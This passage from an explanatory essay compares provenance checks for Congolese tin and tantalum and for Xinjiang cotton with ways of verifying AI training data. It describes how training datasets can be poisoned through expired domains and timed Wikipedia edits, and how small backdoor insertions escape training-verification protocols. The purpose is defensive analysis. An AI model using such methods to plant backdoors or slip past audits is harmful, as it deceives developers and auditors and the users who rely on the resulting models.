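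A developer can't plant examples of a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. An attacker who learns which kinds auditors train on can choose another, and an auditor whose pay depends on finding planted items has little reason to look for anything else. The developer can change the items for every audit and add new kinds as researchers publish new attacks, but the test still won't cover an attacker's unpublished method.

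## Tagged minerals from Congo, and digital signatures on data

Since an auditor can miss an unfamiliar kind of poison, a buyer may also want proof of where its data came from and whether anyone has changed it. The electronics industry has spent more than a decade seeking similar proof for metals. In central Africa it relies mainly on numbered tags attached to bags of ore, and there is good evidence that many bags have been tagged with the wrong mine. Digital records prevent some kinds of fraud that tags allow, but both systems rely on whoever makes the first entry to record the origin correctly.

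### How a bag of ore gets its tag

Tin, tantalum and tungsten, known together as the 3T minerals, go into solder, capacitors and other electronic parts. In the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, people dig much of the ore by hand at small mines, and armed groups raise money by taxing the diggers and traders. Around 2010, the tin industry set up the International Tin Supply Chain Initiative (ITSCI) to keep such ore out of its supply. Two trade bodies run the scheme, the International Tin Association and the Tantalum-Niobium International Study Center. It operates in Congo, Rwanda and Burundi, and works like this:

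1. Inspectors visit a mine and rate it. A "green" mine has no armed groups or child labor and may sell ore for export.
2. A government agent weighs a bag of ore from the mine, closes it with a numbered tag, and writes the number, weight, date and mine in a logbook.
3. When a trader cleans or combines ore from several bags, an agent attaches new tags and records which old ones they replace.
4. The exporter sends the tag numbers with the shipment, so that the smelter can trace the ore back through the logbooks.

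If the agent writes down the wrong mine in step 2, the result can be false even when every later step is done correctly. The first step is also weak. A green rating is supposed to be renewed every year, but a Congolese official told US government auditors that inspectors had visited only about two-thirds of the country's small mines between 2017 and 2021.

### Company reports under section 1502

These tags matter to companies far from Congo because of section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which the US Congress passed in 2010. Under the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule that implements it, companies have had to report every year since 2014 on their use of 3T minerals and gold. A company first asks whether the minerals might come from Congo or a neighboring country. If it has reason to think so, it must investigate their source and chain of custody, but it may still buy them.

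*Conflict Minerals* (2024), by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, examined a random sample of the 1,017 reports that companies filed in 2023. About 95% of the companies had surveyed their suppliers, mainly to find out which smelters processed the metal. About 79% had used data from a program that audits smelters. A smelter may show its auditor the tagging records, so an electronics maker several steps removed from the smelter can end up relying on a Congolese logbook entry it has never seen.

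Of the companies that investigated, about 62% could not determine whether their minerals came from the region. Only 15% said they could tell whether the minerals had financed armed groups, and all of these said the minerals had not. Seven of the 1,017 companies submitted an independent audit of their investigation.

Companies still have to file conflict minerals disclosures, but the SEC is not enforcing some of the due diligence provisions, according to *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026), a note from the law firm Skadden. In its report for 2025, Apple said it found "no reasonable basis for concluding" that any smelter in its supply chain had financed armed groups in the region. According to 9to5Mac, Apple based this on smelter audits, traceability programs, independent reporting and information from suppliers.

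GAO found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo, and found that violence had spread around small gold mines. The SEC disputed some of the findings and methods. A law like this can fail to reduce violence even if every tag is accurate. Tagging may have helped locally, since households near traced mines reported less interference from undisciplined soldiers.

### More tagged ore than the mines produced

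In April 2022, the campaign group Global Witness published *The ITSCI laundromat*, based on field research in more than ten mining areas and over 90 interviews. Its best-known finding comes from a simple comparison. Government statistics show how much tagged ore each mine supposedly supplied, and officials and people in the industry estimated how much each mine could produce. The part that the mines cannot account for is

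unexplained share = (tagged ore − estimated production) ÷ tagged ore.

Global Witness' follow-up, *ITSCI is unwilling to address its failures* (2022), gives the figures for seven green mines in the Nzibira area in the first three months of 2021.

| Mine | Tagged ore (kg) | Estimated production (kg) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahamba | 5,250 | 438 | 12 |
| Kanyungu | 4,575 | 1,050 | 4 |
| Mushangi | 11,307 | 6,852 | 2 |
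| Zola-Zola | 16,028 | 1,710 | 9 |
| Chembeke | 22,825 | 348 | 66 |
| Chaminyago | 8,012 | 1,920 | 4 |
| Tshosho | 14,862 | 3,810 | 4 |
| Total | 82,859 | 16,128 | 5 |

The unexplained share is about 80%. In the Luhago area, agents tagged 29,916 kg against estimated production of 2,022 kg, which leaves 93% unexplained. The government agency responsible for the tags gave Global Witness a lower figure of 24,906 kg, which still leaves 92% unexplained. Global Witness rounds the share to about 90%.

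Estimates of a small mine's output are rough, but even if the seven Nzibira mines had produced twice the estimated amount, 61% of the tagged ore would still have come from elsewhere.

According to Global Witness, officials admitted that agents around Nzibira and Luhago commonly tagged ore from illicit sources, and that many of the approved mines there were not productive. Local officials, traders and others said that some of this ore came from mines with armed groups or child workers.

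Ore also moved between neighboring concessions in North Kivu province. A company called SMB left ITSCI at the end of 2018. Recorded production on its land fell from 800 tonnes in 2017 to barely 120 in 2021. Over the same period, recorded production on the neighboring SAKIMA concession, where ITSCI still operated, rose from just over 100 tonnes to 843. Aerial images showed well over a thousand miners still working on SMB's land and several SAKIMA mines abandoned or nearly abandoned.

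The third way was to smuggle ore across the border into Rwanda, where it could be tagged as Rwandan. A manager who helped set up the tagging scheme there estimated that smuggled ore made up 90% of Rwanda's 3T exports in the scheme's first years. That is one person's estimate, and ITSCI disputes the production figures behind it.

### ITSCI's reply

ITSCI (2022) rejected the allegations of wrongdoing and called the claim of systemic failure an "extraordinary exaggeration". It argues that Global Witness judged it against a promise it never made, since it does not certify minerals as conflict-free. ITSCI looks for risks in a dangerous region, reports them and works with local people to reduce them, as OECD guidance recommends. It warns that demanding a guarantee could drive buyers away from the region altogether and harm the miners.

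ITSCI also points to its own disclosures. With 120 permanent field staff, it reported 1,325 incidents in 2021, of which 876 concerned the chain of custody, including tagging problems and implausible production. Another 120 incidents involved armed groups outside the state's control, though only 14 directly affected the mineral trade. An organization trying to hide fraud would be unlikely to publish so many reports of it, but Global Witness alleges that ITSCI left out or played down the most damaging ones. Global Witness cites a consultant's 2015 investigation, which it says confirmed serious contamination at Nzibira. ITSCI says the report lacked evidence and contained false accusations.

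ITSCI says about 25 legitimate mines supplied the ore at Nzibira, and that Global Witness counted only the seven with green ratings. This is arithmetically possible if the other 18 or so mines produced about 3.7 tonnes each in the quarter, compared with an average of 2.3 tonnes at the seven. ITSCI considers it unlikely or highly improbable that ore reached Nzibira from two of the suspect mines that Global Witness names. It says a third group of mines joined the scheme after security there improved. It also says it recorded far less tagged ore in the other area than Global Witness reported, but it did not publish those records.

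ITSCI also denies any conflict of interest, saying that it runs at cost and that the two people who govern it represent nonprofit associations. Global Witness replies that the members of those associations are the main buyers of the region's minerals. ITSCI attributes the decline in SMB's production in North Kivu largely to new boundaries that cut its miners off from a river where they washed ore.

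Global Witness's best answer is that the government statistics for Nzibira list only the seven green mines. If ITSCI is right that other legitimate mines supplied the missing ore, agents must have recorded it under the wrong mines. The two sides disagree about whether the ore was illicit, but either way a buyer could not rely on the records to show which mine it came from.

### The dispute over recognition

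The OECD had earlier found ITSCI's standard to be in line with its guidance, and ITSCI called its standards "100% aligned" when it answered the allegations in *Conflict minerals due diligence scheme failing in Africa, group warns*, a report in the trade publication GTR. A scheme with good written rules can still produce bad tags if its agents don't follow them. Assessments therefore typically examine how a program applies its rules as well as what they require, as the London Metal Exchange explains in an update on its own standards (LME, 2024).

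Many companies cite smelter audits by the Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI), an industry body. RMI stopped recognizing ITSCI in November 2022, so smelters using ITSCI's tags had to make further checks to pass the audits. Argus' *Ta, W consumers curb buying on ITSCI, RMI dispute* (2024) reports that some buyers of tantalum and tungsten ore then stopped buying from the region. ITSCI suspended its application for renewed recognition in December 2023, saying RMI's process was unclear.

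In July 2024, RMI declined to consider the application for at least another year. RMI said ITSCI had not accepted all of its terms and had given limited answers about how it was handling the growing conflict. A 2022 assessment of ITSCI had also not included visits to high-risk production sites in Congo. ITSCI (2024) replied that its information remained valuable for companies' due diligence, and called the decision unfair because RMI had not paused recognition for other programs.

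### Rubaya's coltan since 2024

The origin of tantalum became even more important in April 2024, when the armed group M23, which Rwanda supports, took control of Rubaya, a mining area that produces about 15% of the world's tantalum. UN experts estimate that M23 earns $800,000 a month there. M23 then captured the city of Goma in January 2025 and, for a time, the territory of Walikale. ITSCI withdrew from Walikale, according to Argus' *Minerals monitor ITSCI withdraws from Walikale in DRC* (2025). ITSCI reported in August 2026 that tagging had resumed in Walikale but remained suspended around Rubaya and in most of South Kivu province.

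Rubaya's ore therefore cannot get a legitimate tag, but it still reaches the market. Global Witness' *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026) traces more than 2,000 tonnes of smuggled coltan, a tantalum ore, into global supply chains. It alleges that smugglers take the ore to Rwanda, where the ITSCI scheme launders it. A summary of the investigation, published with a response from Amazon (2026), adds that all eight smelters processing Rwandan coltan had passed RMI's audits.

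Argus (2026) reported that tantalum ore prices in Rwanda jumped when a landslide at Rubaya killed more than 200 people in January 2026 and halted the flow of ore. This is separate evidence of the route from Rubaya to Rwanda, because the jump would be surprising if Rwanda's exporters did not depend on Rubaya's ore.

ITSCI answers that much of Rwanda's trade now takes place outside its scheme. It recorded 6,646 tonnes of 3T exports from Rwanda in 2025, about half of the official total of 13,295 tonnes. ITSCI's figure fell 11% from the year before, while the official total rose 33%. ITSCI reasonably concludes that the increase did not pass through its supply chains, but the totals cannot show whether the ore that did get an ITSCI tag came from Rwanda. ITSCI acknowledges a high risk of smuggling and has suspended six exporters for failing to show adequate due diligence. Rwanda has also refused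 to let experts use a chemical test for the ore's origin, according to a Global Witness report carried by Witness Radio.

### Four kinds of digital record

A data buyer can use records that are much harder to forge than a tag or logbook. NSA and its partner agencies recommend four, each of which protects against something another does not.

**A cryptographic hash** is the fingerprint that lets a buyer detect changes to a file. One common method, SHA-256, gives a number 256 binary digits long for a file of any size. If the vendor publishes H(x), the hash of file x, the buyer checks whether the file that arrives, x′, satisfies

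H(x′) = H(x).

The chance that another file would match by accident is 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or roughly 1 in 10⁷⁷. Even a dishonest vendor trying to prepare two different files with the same hash would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts by trial and error, far more than any computer can make.

If the hashes match, the buyer has the same file as whoever computed the published hash. But an intruder who replaces the file on a vendor's website may be able to replace the hash beside it too.

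**A digital signature** deals with this problem because the vendor signs H(x) with its secret key, and an intruder without that key cannot produce a valid signature for a replacement file. A valid signature proves only that someone with the key signed exactly this file. That person may be an intruder who stole the key, or may not have read the file. The agencies advise that the vendor sign the original data and that each person who revises it sign the new version. They also recommend newer signature methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

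A vendor could still sign a second version of the data later, give it an old date and quietly discard the first. **An append-only log** makes this detectable. Each new entry includes the hash of everything before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ together with entry n).

If someone alters entry 12, then h₁₂ changes, and so does every later hash. A buyer who saved h₅₀₀ last year can ask for the first 500 entries today and check whether any have changed. Someone outside the vendor has to keep those saved values, because a vendor that holds the only copy can rebuild the whole log. A blockchain is one form of such a log, with copies held by many parties. People in the minerals trade told GAO that a weakness of blockchain is that it relies on the accuracy of the information first entered.

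**Content credentials** are signed notes, attached to the file itself, that can record who made a picture, what software they used and how they edited it. They help when a file passes through many hands, but if a program strips them out, the buyer is left with no history. NSA and its partners caution that credentials do not let anyone determine whether the content is "true".

Suppose the writer who planted the sixty lemonade answers works for a vendor that uses all four.

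| Record | What the buyer can establish | How the lemonade gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The answers have not changed since the vendor computed it | They already recommended Larkfield |
| Signature | Someone with the writer's key signed them | The writer signed them willingly |
| Append-only log | The writer's entry came before the reviewer's, and nobody has rewritten either | The reviewer noticed nothing wrong |
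| Content credentials | The writer used an ordinary word processor and edited each answer twice | The recorded history is accurate |

All four checks pass because they compare files, keys and entries only with one another, not with any standard for a safe answer.

### Poisoning through expired web addresses

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, tested how much of this protection public datasets had. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures from their original sites. An attacker who buys an expired domain can give later users a different picture from the one the dataset's maintainer checked.

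The researchers could have controlled at least 0.01% of the about 408 million pictures listed in LAION-400M, or roughly 41,000 pictures, for $60 a year. COYO-700M was vulnerable from the day it came out. Its makers had taken nearly a year to collect it, so 0.1% of its pictures were already on expired sites, which an attacker could buy for less than $1,000 in total.

To find out whether people still downloaded these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought a few expired addresses from each of ten datasets and recorded the requests. They could have poisoned more than 800 downloads, but returned an error message instead of a picture. In a separate test on their own computers, they replaced 1,000 pictures in LAION-400M (0.00025% of the total) and trained a model on the result. The attack made the model misidentify a chosen picture 60% of the time. They also checked two of the datasets for signs that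 someone had already used this method and found none.

Hashing stops this attack. The maintainer records a hash of every picture when first collecting it, and the download program discards any picture that no longer matches its hash. Six of the datasets added such hashes after the researchers warned their maintainers. The researchers also added a hash check to the most popular download program.

However, a strict hash check also rejects many harmless pictures, because websites often resize or recompress them. One dataset had 3.3 million pictures in 2018. About 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had the same hash, so a strict check would discard about 62% of the pictures that remained. Some hashes ignore small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture whose hash matches the original's.

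Someone also has to check the hashes. Two of the older face datasets already came with hashes, but nearly all of the programs people used to download the data did not check them. Three large collections released after the researchers first published their findings came without hashes.

### Edits timed to a Wikipedia snapshot

Hashing offers no protection against the other attack that Carlini and colleagues studied. Many training datasets use the snapshot of the whole encyclopedia that Wikipedia publishes twice a month, because Wikipedia doesn't let developers' programs copy its live pages. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a malicious edit made just before the snapshot stays in that copy permanently. The snapshots follow a predictable schedule, so an attacker can time edits to be included. The researchers estimated that an attacker could get harmful edits into 6.5% of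 English articles, with estimates for other language editions ranging from about 1% to 25%. They made no edits themselves, and Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing would probably keep a real attacker well below these figures.

A hash of the snapshot would not help a developer detect the bad edits. Wikipedia would compute the hash from pages that already contained them, so a match would show only that the developer's copy was identical to the poisoned snapshot.

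What does help is giving people time to notice. Wikipedia could copy its pages in random order over 24 hours. Volunteers take about 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so an attacker who didn't know when each page's turn would come would fail for roughly

1 − 2.5 ÷ 24 ≈ 90%

of pages. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. On the researchers' figures, editors undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the wait would cut the number that survive by a factor of five. Both defenses depend on an editor recognizing the edit as bad. One that reads naturally could stay in the article for years.

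General web crawls are even harder to protect, because there is no trusted original to hash and no editor to wait for. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a developer could trust a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many sites, which would force an attacker to control many sites. All of their defenses assume that the people who maintain the dataset are honest, which a buyer can't assume of a data vendor.

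### Where a digital record is better than a tag

A mineral tag identifies a bag, but nothing ties the tag to the ore inside. Someone can open the bag and change the contents, or put an unused tag on a bag from another mine. In 2025, ITSCI stopped supplying tags to several Rwandan companies that had also begun using other tracing services, because it lacked controls to prevent misuse. A hash cannot be moved to different data, because the buyer computes it from the content. If an intruder replaces even one answer after the vendor has signed the dataset, the buyer's check fails.

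Processing also does less damage to the record for data than for ore. Nobody can separate mixed ore, but a developer can mix five vendors' datasets and still match every answer to its original hash. If the developer's own software shortens or reformats the answers, the hashes change, but the developer can keep both versions and sign a note describing the changes. It can also rerun the software on the original and check that the result matches the altered version. The agencies recommend storing each altered item as a new entry and stopping a training run if the signed database fails its check.

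This advantage ends with training, which turns the data into adjustments to a model's weights, with no separate files left in the model to hash. Anyone who wants to know what went into the finished model has to test the model itself.

Data vendors can also make false entries like those Global Witness describes at Nzibira. A writer can copy recipes from a forum or have a chatbot produce them, and sign them as original work. The signature would be valid, just as the tags on Chembeke's ore were genuine. But a buyer could use the same comparison that exposed Chembeke. If a good answer takes half an hour to write, one person can produce about 80 in a 40-hour week. If a log shows 900 answers under one writer's key in a week, most of them probably came from somewhere else. This check would not have caught the writer with the lemonade, who needed less than a week to write all sixty answers by hand.

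## Xinjiang cotton tests and proofs of which data trained a model

A digital log, like a tag on a bag of ore, is reliable only if its first entry is honest. Cotton buyers can also check a supplier's paperwork by testing the fiber, which keeps chemical traces of where it grew. Importers and customs officers came to rely on these tests after auditors left Xinjiang, a region of northwest China. Training data carries no such traces, but an outsider can check which data a developer used to train a model.

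### Why auditors left Xinjiang

Xinjiang is home to the Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim peoples, and human rights groups say that many of them face forced labor. In September 2020, five organizations that audited suppliers there said they would stop. Human Rights Watch (2020) names them as Bureau Veritas, TÜV SÜD, Sumerra, Worldwide Responsible Accredited Production and RINA, the firm that had certified Ali Enterprises. The Better Cotton Initiative, which promotes responsible cotton farming, left Xinjiang the following month.

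The auditors could not interview workers safely. One experienced auditor told Human Rights Watch that the authorities tracked his emails and movements and used facial recognition. Any worker who spoke to an auditor might be in danger. The Trusted Professional, an accountants' publication, cites press reports that the Chinese government had detained auditors who tried to inspect sites. The Chinese government denies that there is any forced Uyghur labor, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China*.

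Before the auditors left, companies had used their findings to defend buying from the region. *A Letter regarding Xinjiang from Adrian Zenz and Scott Nova* (2020) describes how Costco cited a factory audit to explain an order for hundreds of thousands of baby pajamas. Zenz and Nova argue that an audit without candid interviews can prolong abuses by giving the buyer a reason to keep buying.

Interviews can also fail in less repressive places. The auditing company ELEVATE surveyed workers in Bangladesh through a phone app, and 30% said they had experienced or witnessed sexual harassment. Only 0.18% of its audits there reported inhumane treatment of any kind. The real gap is probably wider, because the 30% is a share of individual workers, while each audit covers a whole factory.

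### The reversed burden of proof

Without credible audits, US officials had little hope of proving forced labor in individual shipments, so Congress required importers to prove its absence. An earlier bill, which the House of Representatives passed by 406 votes to 3, described audits in Xinjiang as unreliable, according to WITA's *What Forced Labor in Xinjiang Means for Supply Chain Due Diligence*.

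The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 117-78* (2021), took effect in June 2022. US Customs must presume that forced labor went into any goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by certain listed companies elsewhere, and keep them out. An importer has two ways to get a detained shipment released:

- It can show that the goods contain nothing from Xinjiang or a listed company, so the presumption doesn't apply.
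- It can accept that the presumption applies and show by "clear and convincing evidence" that nobody used forced labor. It must also have followed official guidance and answered every question from Customs, which has to publish the evidence behind any exception.

An importer can attempt the first with shipping records and laboratory tests. The second requires evidence about working conditions, which auditors could no longer collect.

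Glover (2023), in *$30m fashion imports stopped for UFLPA checks*, reports that by March 2023 Customs had stopped 631 shipments of clothing, shoes and textiles worth $29.55 million. It had refused 261 and cleared 136, or about a third of those decided. The rest were pending. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, describes the release rate across all goods as low and adds that the official figures don't separate the two kinds of release.

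Customs expects detailed records. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, reads the latest guidance for importers to mean that sworn statements, redacted records and untranslated documents are unlikely to be enough. Customs may deny an importer's request for an exception if information about even one supplier is missing.

### How a laboratory infers where cotton grew

Isotopes are versions of an element whose atoms differ slightly in weight. The mix of heavy and light oxygen and hydrogen in rainwater varies from place to place, and a cotton plant builds that water into its fiber. Carbon adds information about the air and the plant's growing conditions. Eckmann and Beussman (2026), in *Differentiation of Cotton Fabrics Using Stable Isotope Ratio Mass Spectrometry*, express each measurement as

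δ = (heavy-to-light ratio in the sample ÷ the same ratio in a standard) − 1,

in parts per thousand. A laboratory then compares the sample with a library of measurements from cotton of known origin, as Quartz explains. If the sample resembles the Xinjiang entries, the laboratory reports it as "consistent with" Xinjiang, which is weaker than saying that it came from there.

Published studies of accuracy are small. *Discrimination of unprocessed cotton on the basis of geographic origin* (2014) reports on raw cotton from 17 US sources and 15 foreign ones. The researchers grouped the samples by similarity, which put 15 of the 17 US samples in one group and misplaced the other two (12%). Eckmann and Beussman could tell apart all eight finished products they tested, including shirts, towels and gauze, but they did not test whether a laboratory could name the country each came from.

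They also found that test results can vary within one garment. In one undershirt, the oxygen value was 30.3 for the cloth and 11.3 for the sewing thread, which often contains synthetic fiber. In another, the back panel differed from the front and sleeves, perhaps because the maker cut it from a different roll.

Blends are harder still, because mixing two cottons averages their values. The table shows three of the products and a calculated half-and-half blend of the first two.

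| | Oxygen | Hydrogen | Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleached cloth | 33.8 | −12 | −25.6 |
| Gauze | 22 | −65 | −26.8 |
| Blend of cloth and gauze | 27.9 | −38.5 | −26.2 |
| Towel | 28.1 | −37 | −25.1 |

The blend would be mistaken for the towel if a laboratory measured only oxygen and hydrogen. Carbon distinguishes them, because the towel's carbon value varied by only about 0.1 between measurements. Measuring more elements makes such mistakes less likely, but a blend could still resemble cotton from a third place on every element measured.

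The library also limits what a laboratory can conclude. Wang, Jiang and colleagues call for many more reference samples and for combining isotope analysis with other methods in *棉纤维产地溯源技术及研究进展*, a review by a Chinese textile inspection institute. Isotope values can shift as water supplies change, so a library needs updating, but foreign laboratories probably find it hard to collect fresh samples in Xinjiang.

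Two other tests use DNA. A laboratory can read the cotton's own DNA to identify the plant variety, but the variety indicates a region only if farmers elsewhere grow different ones. Eurofins' *How isotopic testing verifies the origin of cotton*, a page from a company that sells isotope tests, cautions that some stages of processing can affect DNA results, while isotope values generally survive dyeing. A company can also mark raw cotton with a DNA tag and look for the tag in the finished goods. Applied DNA Sciences does this, according to Stony Brook University's *Why Banned Cotton From China Is So Hard to Keep Out* (2023).

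### Test results from 2022 to 2024

US Customs had three batches of clothing and shoes tested after the law took effect. Reuters' *US Customs finds garments made with banned Chinese cotton* (2023) reports that 13 of the 86 tests, or 15%, were consistent with cotton from Xinjiang. Ten of the 13 came from the 37 garments in the May 2023 batch, and the other three came from 49 tests in the two earlier batches. Customs says it concentrates on the riskiest goods and hasn't explained how it chose these, so the 15% is not a reliable estimate for imports in general.

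In a larger study, Applied DNA Sciences and the isotope laboratory Stratum Reservoir found Xinjiang cotton in 156 of 822 samples (19%) between February 2023 and March 2024, according to Apparel Insider's *Tests finds widespread presence of Xinjiang cotton*. Of the positive samples, 57% had a claimed US origin, according to Just Style's *Xinjiang cotton widespread despite US UFLPA legislation*. Two-thirds were blends with cotton from elsewhere.

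Both companies sell tests, so they benefit from alarming results, and they declined to name the retailers, as The Japan Times (2024) notes. Fashion Dive adds that some of the products were on sale outside the United States, where the import ban doesn't apply. Neither set of results shows how much the law reduced the use of Xinjiang cotton, because there are no comparable figures from before the law.

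Errors matter more for a single garment than for the overall picture. If a test detects a share s of real Xinjiang cotton and wrongly flags a share f of other cotton, the true share of samples containing Xinjiang cotton is

p = (0.19 − f) ÷ (s − f).

Suppose s is 90% and f is 10%. Then p is about 11%, which is still a lot of banned cotton. But nearly half of the positive results would be wrong, so an importer would need more than one test before accusing a supplier.

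Customs treats the tests as one piece of evidence among several. An official told Reuters that isotope testing is "not a silver bullet", because a test on yarn doesn't show that the same yarn went into the shipment. Victoria's Secret, Ralph Lauren and Shein also use the tests, and have hired Oritain, a New Zealand testing company, to check their suppliers' claims about origin.

### Checking a training run by repeating parts of it

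No laboratory test can establish the origin of an answer to a cooking question, because the answer reads the same whether its supposed author wrote it or copied it from a forum. Training, however, is a computation that someone else can repeat. If a developer claims that certain data produced a certain model, a verifier can rerun part of the training and check whether the weights match.

This would help a company that buys a finished model, or a developer that hires a contractor to fine-tune one. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, designed a cheaper protocol:

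1. The trainer computes a hash of every item in the dataset and combines them, together with a number of its choice, into a single value called a seed. The seed fixes both the model's random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one letter in one item would change both.
2. The trainer trains the model and saves its weights at regular intervals. These saved copies are called checkpoints, and the training between two of them is a segment.
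3. The verifier receives the data, code and checkpoints, recomputes the seed, and confirms that the starting weights and data order match it.
4. For each segment, the verifier tests about 1% of the items to see whether the model had just learned them.
5. The verifier measures how far the weights moved in each segment and looks for unusual jumps.
6. The verifier repeats the suspicious segments and a few random ones, then checks that the new weights land close to the reported checkpoints. They won't match exactly, because computer hardware introduces small random differences.

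The first step stops a dishonest trainer from starting with a model trained on secret data and inventing a harmless-looking training history that ends at the same weights.

Step 4 relies on a short-lived kind of memorization. Let the loss be a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. The verifier calculates

memorization = average loss on items kept out of training − loss on this item.

This value jumps just after the model trains on an item and then fades. If the claimed items show no jump, the trainer may have skipped them or made up the checkpoint.

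Testing 1% of the items takes about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. In the main experiment, a small GPT-2 model trained on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments, so each repeated segment would add another 5.6%.

### The additions that this protocol misses

Step 4 can't expose secret data, because the verifier doesn't have that data to test. Choi and colleagues therefore tried hiding extra data in a single segment. They added 50% more web text in one test and 5% more data, all computer code, in another. Both additions moved the weights unusually far, and repeating the segment confirmed that something was wrong. With an even smaller model, repeating the segment also revealed an addition of about 3%.

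A backdoor can need far less data than a 5% addition. A segment of the GPT-2 run held about 490 million tokens, so 5% was roughly 25 million. The 250 poisoned documents from the October 2025 experiments, at 1,680 tokens each, would total 420,000 tokens, or less than 0.1% of one segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol doesn't catch small additions and so can't yet detect inserted backdoors.

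Repeating random segments wouldn't solve this. If the trainer hid the documents in one segment out of 18, a verifier who repeated two at random would have an 11% chance of picking it. Even if the verifier picked it, the random differences between honest runs could hide such a small change.

The protocol also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its training data as it goes. The verifier needs suitable hardware and access to the trainer's private data and weights.

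### Checking one training step at a time

Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, proposed a method aimed directly at backdoors, called Proof-of-Training-Steps. A training step is a single update of the weights from one batch of examples. The trainer and auditor begin with the same weights. The trainer performs the step, then reports the new weights along with the batch and settings it claims to have used. The auditor repeats the step on the claimed batch but updates only the model's last layer, or its last few, and accepts the result if

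‖auditor's weights − trainer's weights‖ < ε

for those layers. The limit ε comes from the variation between honest runs.

Updating only the last layer reduces the auditor's computation, and for a single step it should give the same result for that layer as updating the whole model. Over several steps the results diverge, because the trainer is also updating the other layers. In tests on one model, detection got worse as the number of steps between checks grew.

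The researchers fine-tuned four small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, and secretly poisoned part of a batch. For three of the models, checking only the last layer exposed the attack when 10% of the batch was poisoned. For Llama 3.2, that check worked only when at least 50% was poisoned. Poisoning 25% was enough to make Llama refuse ordinary requests on 88% of triggered inputs, so an attack could succeed without the last-layer check exposing it. Checking a few more layers improved detection. The auditor also detected when the trainer secretly ran one to three extra poisoned steps.

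Ten percent is still a large share of a batch to poison. Each batch held 16,384 tokens and no example was longer than 128 tokens, so a batch had room for at least 128 examples. A trainer could add the sixty lemonade answers one per batch, where each would make up less than 1% of the batch, and Seddik and colleagues did not test a share that small.

At best, a check took a third as long as the training step, so checking every step would add at least a third to the time. An auditor could instead check a random tenth of the steps, for about 3% extra. If each check reliably recognized a poisoned step, the chance of catching at least one of 20 would be

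1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%,

but the chance of catching a single poisoned step would be only 10%. The method also requires identical hardware and doesn't suit LoRA, which usually leaves the last layer unchanged. Nobody has shown that it works on large models or in pretraining.

### Proofs that keep the data private

Few developers would hand their data and weights to an outsider. A zero-knowledge proof cryptographically proves a statement without revealing the information behind it. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to a dataset and a model and uses such a proof to show that training on the dataset produced the model. Auditors can later ask questions about the hidden data and verify the answers.

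Such proofs still take too much computation for large models. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) call proving a full training run "prohibitively expensive" and prove something narrower. The developer commits to the finished weights, an auditor picks some text, and the developer proves how well the model scores on it. For a model with 13 billion weights, they proved parts of the calculation in 131 seconds. The proof doesn't establish which data the developer used, and the auditor would learn about a backdoor only if the chosen text triggered it.

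Secure hardware can confirm what software is running on it, which takes less computation than a cryptographic proof. But *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cautions that this can't by itself settle a dispute over which data somebody used, and recommends combining it with provenance records and cryptographic proofs.

### Tracing and recall after an incident

All of these methods compare a model with its declared data. If the sixty lemonade answers are in the declared dataset, the verifier's rerun produces the same backdoor and the same weights, so the model passes. Cotton tests are more useful in this respect because they test for origin, and importers want to exclude cotton from one origin.

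Proofs of training data are more useful after someone has discovered that the data was poisoned. Suppose a vendor reports in June that an intruder altered its March delivery. The developer can use its recorded hashes to find the affected models, return to the checkpoint from before fine-tuning, and train again without the bad data. This is harder in pretraining because the protocol by Choi and colleagues scatters each delivery randomly through the run.

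A customer might also want proof that a particular model did not use the bad delivery, but that assurance would be weaker. If the 50,000 cooking answers averaged 200 tokens, the delivery would total 10 million tokens, or about 2% of one GPT-2 segment, less than the smallest addition that Choi and colleagues tested. An undeclared delivery would be much easier to notice in a fine-tuning run made up mostly of those answers.

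An honest vendor could also benefit. If a developer blames it for a backdoor, the vendor can ask for evidence that the developer's own staff didn't add something during training. A verified training record would at least rule out large undeclared additions.

### Presuming that data is untrusted

A data buyer could reverse the burden of proof, as Congress did, by treating every delivery as untrusted until the seller documented who wrote each item, which tools they used, who edited it and which subcontractors took part. The buyer could still use untrusted data, either only in less important models or only after someone had read all of it.

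Such a rule makes sense because the seller can easily record these facts during the work, while the buyer may never be able to reconstruct them. It would also discourage resellers from passing on data whose source they don't know. But the buyer couldn't require "clear and convincing evidence" that the data is free of poison, because no test can provide it. The rule would have to cover the documents instead, and these could be complete and accurate even if a lone writer had poisoned the answers.

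It would also give sellers a stronger reason to forge records. Customs can check an importer's papers against an isotope test, the method the 2024 study used to find Xinjiang cotton in goods with a claimed US origin. A data buyer has only indirect checks, such as asking whether one person could have written so much in a week. A developer would also have to enforce the rule against itself, possibly while a training run was on hold for the data, whereas Customs enforces it against importers.

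Record-keeping would cost small suppliers the largest share of their revenue. If it cost $60,000 a year, that would be 0.3% of revenue for a vendor with $20 million in sales and 20% for one with $300,000. Choi and colleagues raise the same concern about monitoring rules for AI developers, since large companies can spread the cost more easily. A strict rule could drive out small groups of specialists, whose datasets are often short enough for a buyer to read in full. Buyers could avoid this by supplying the record-keeping software and accepting less paperwork for any delivery they read in full.

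## Mercor, LiteLLM and Delve: a breach at an AI data vendor

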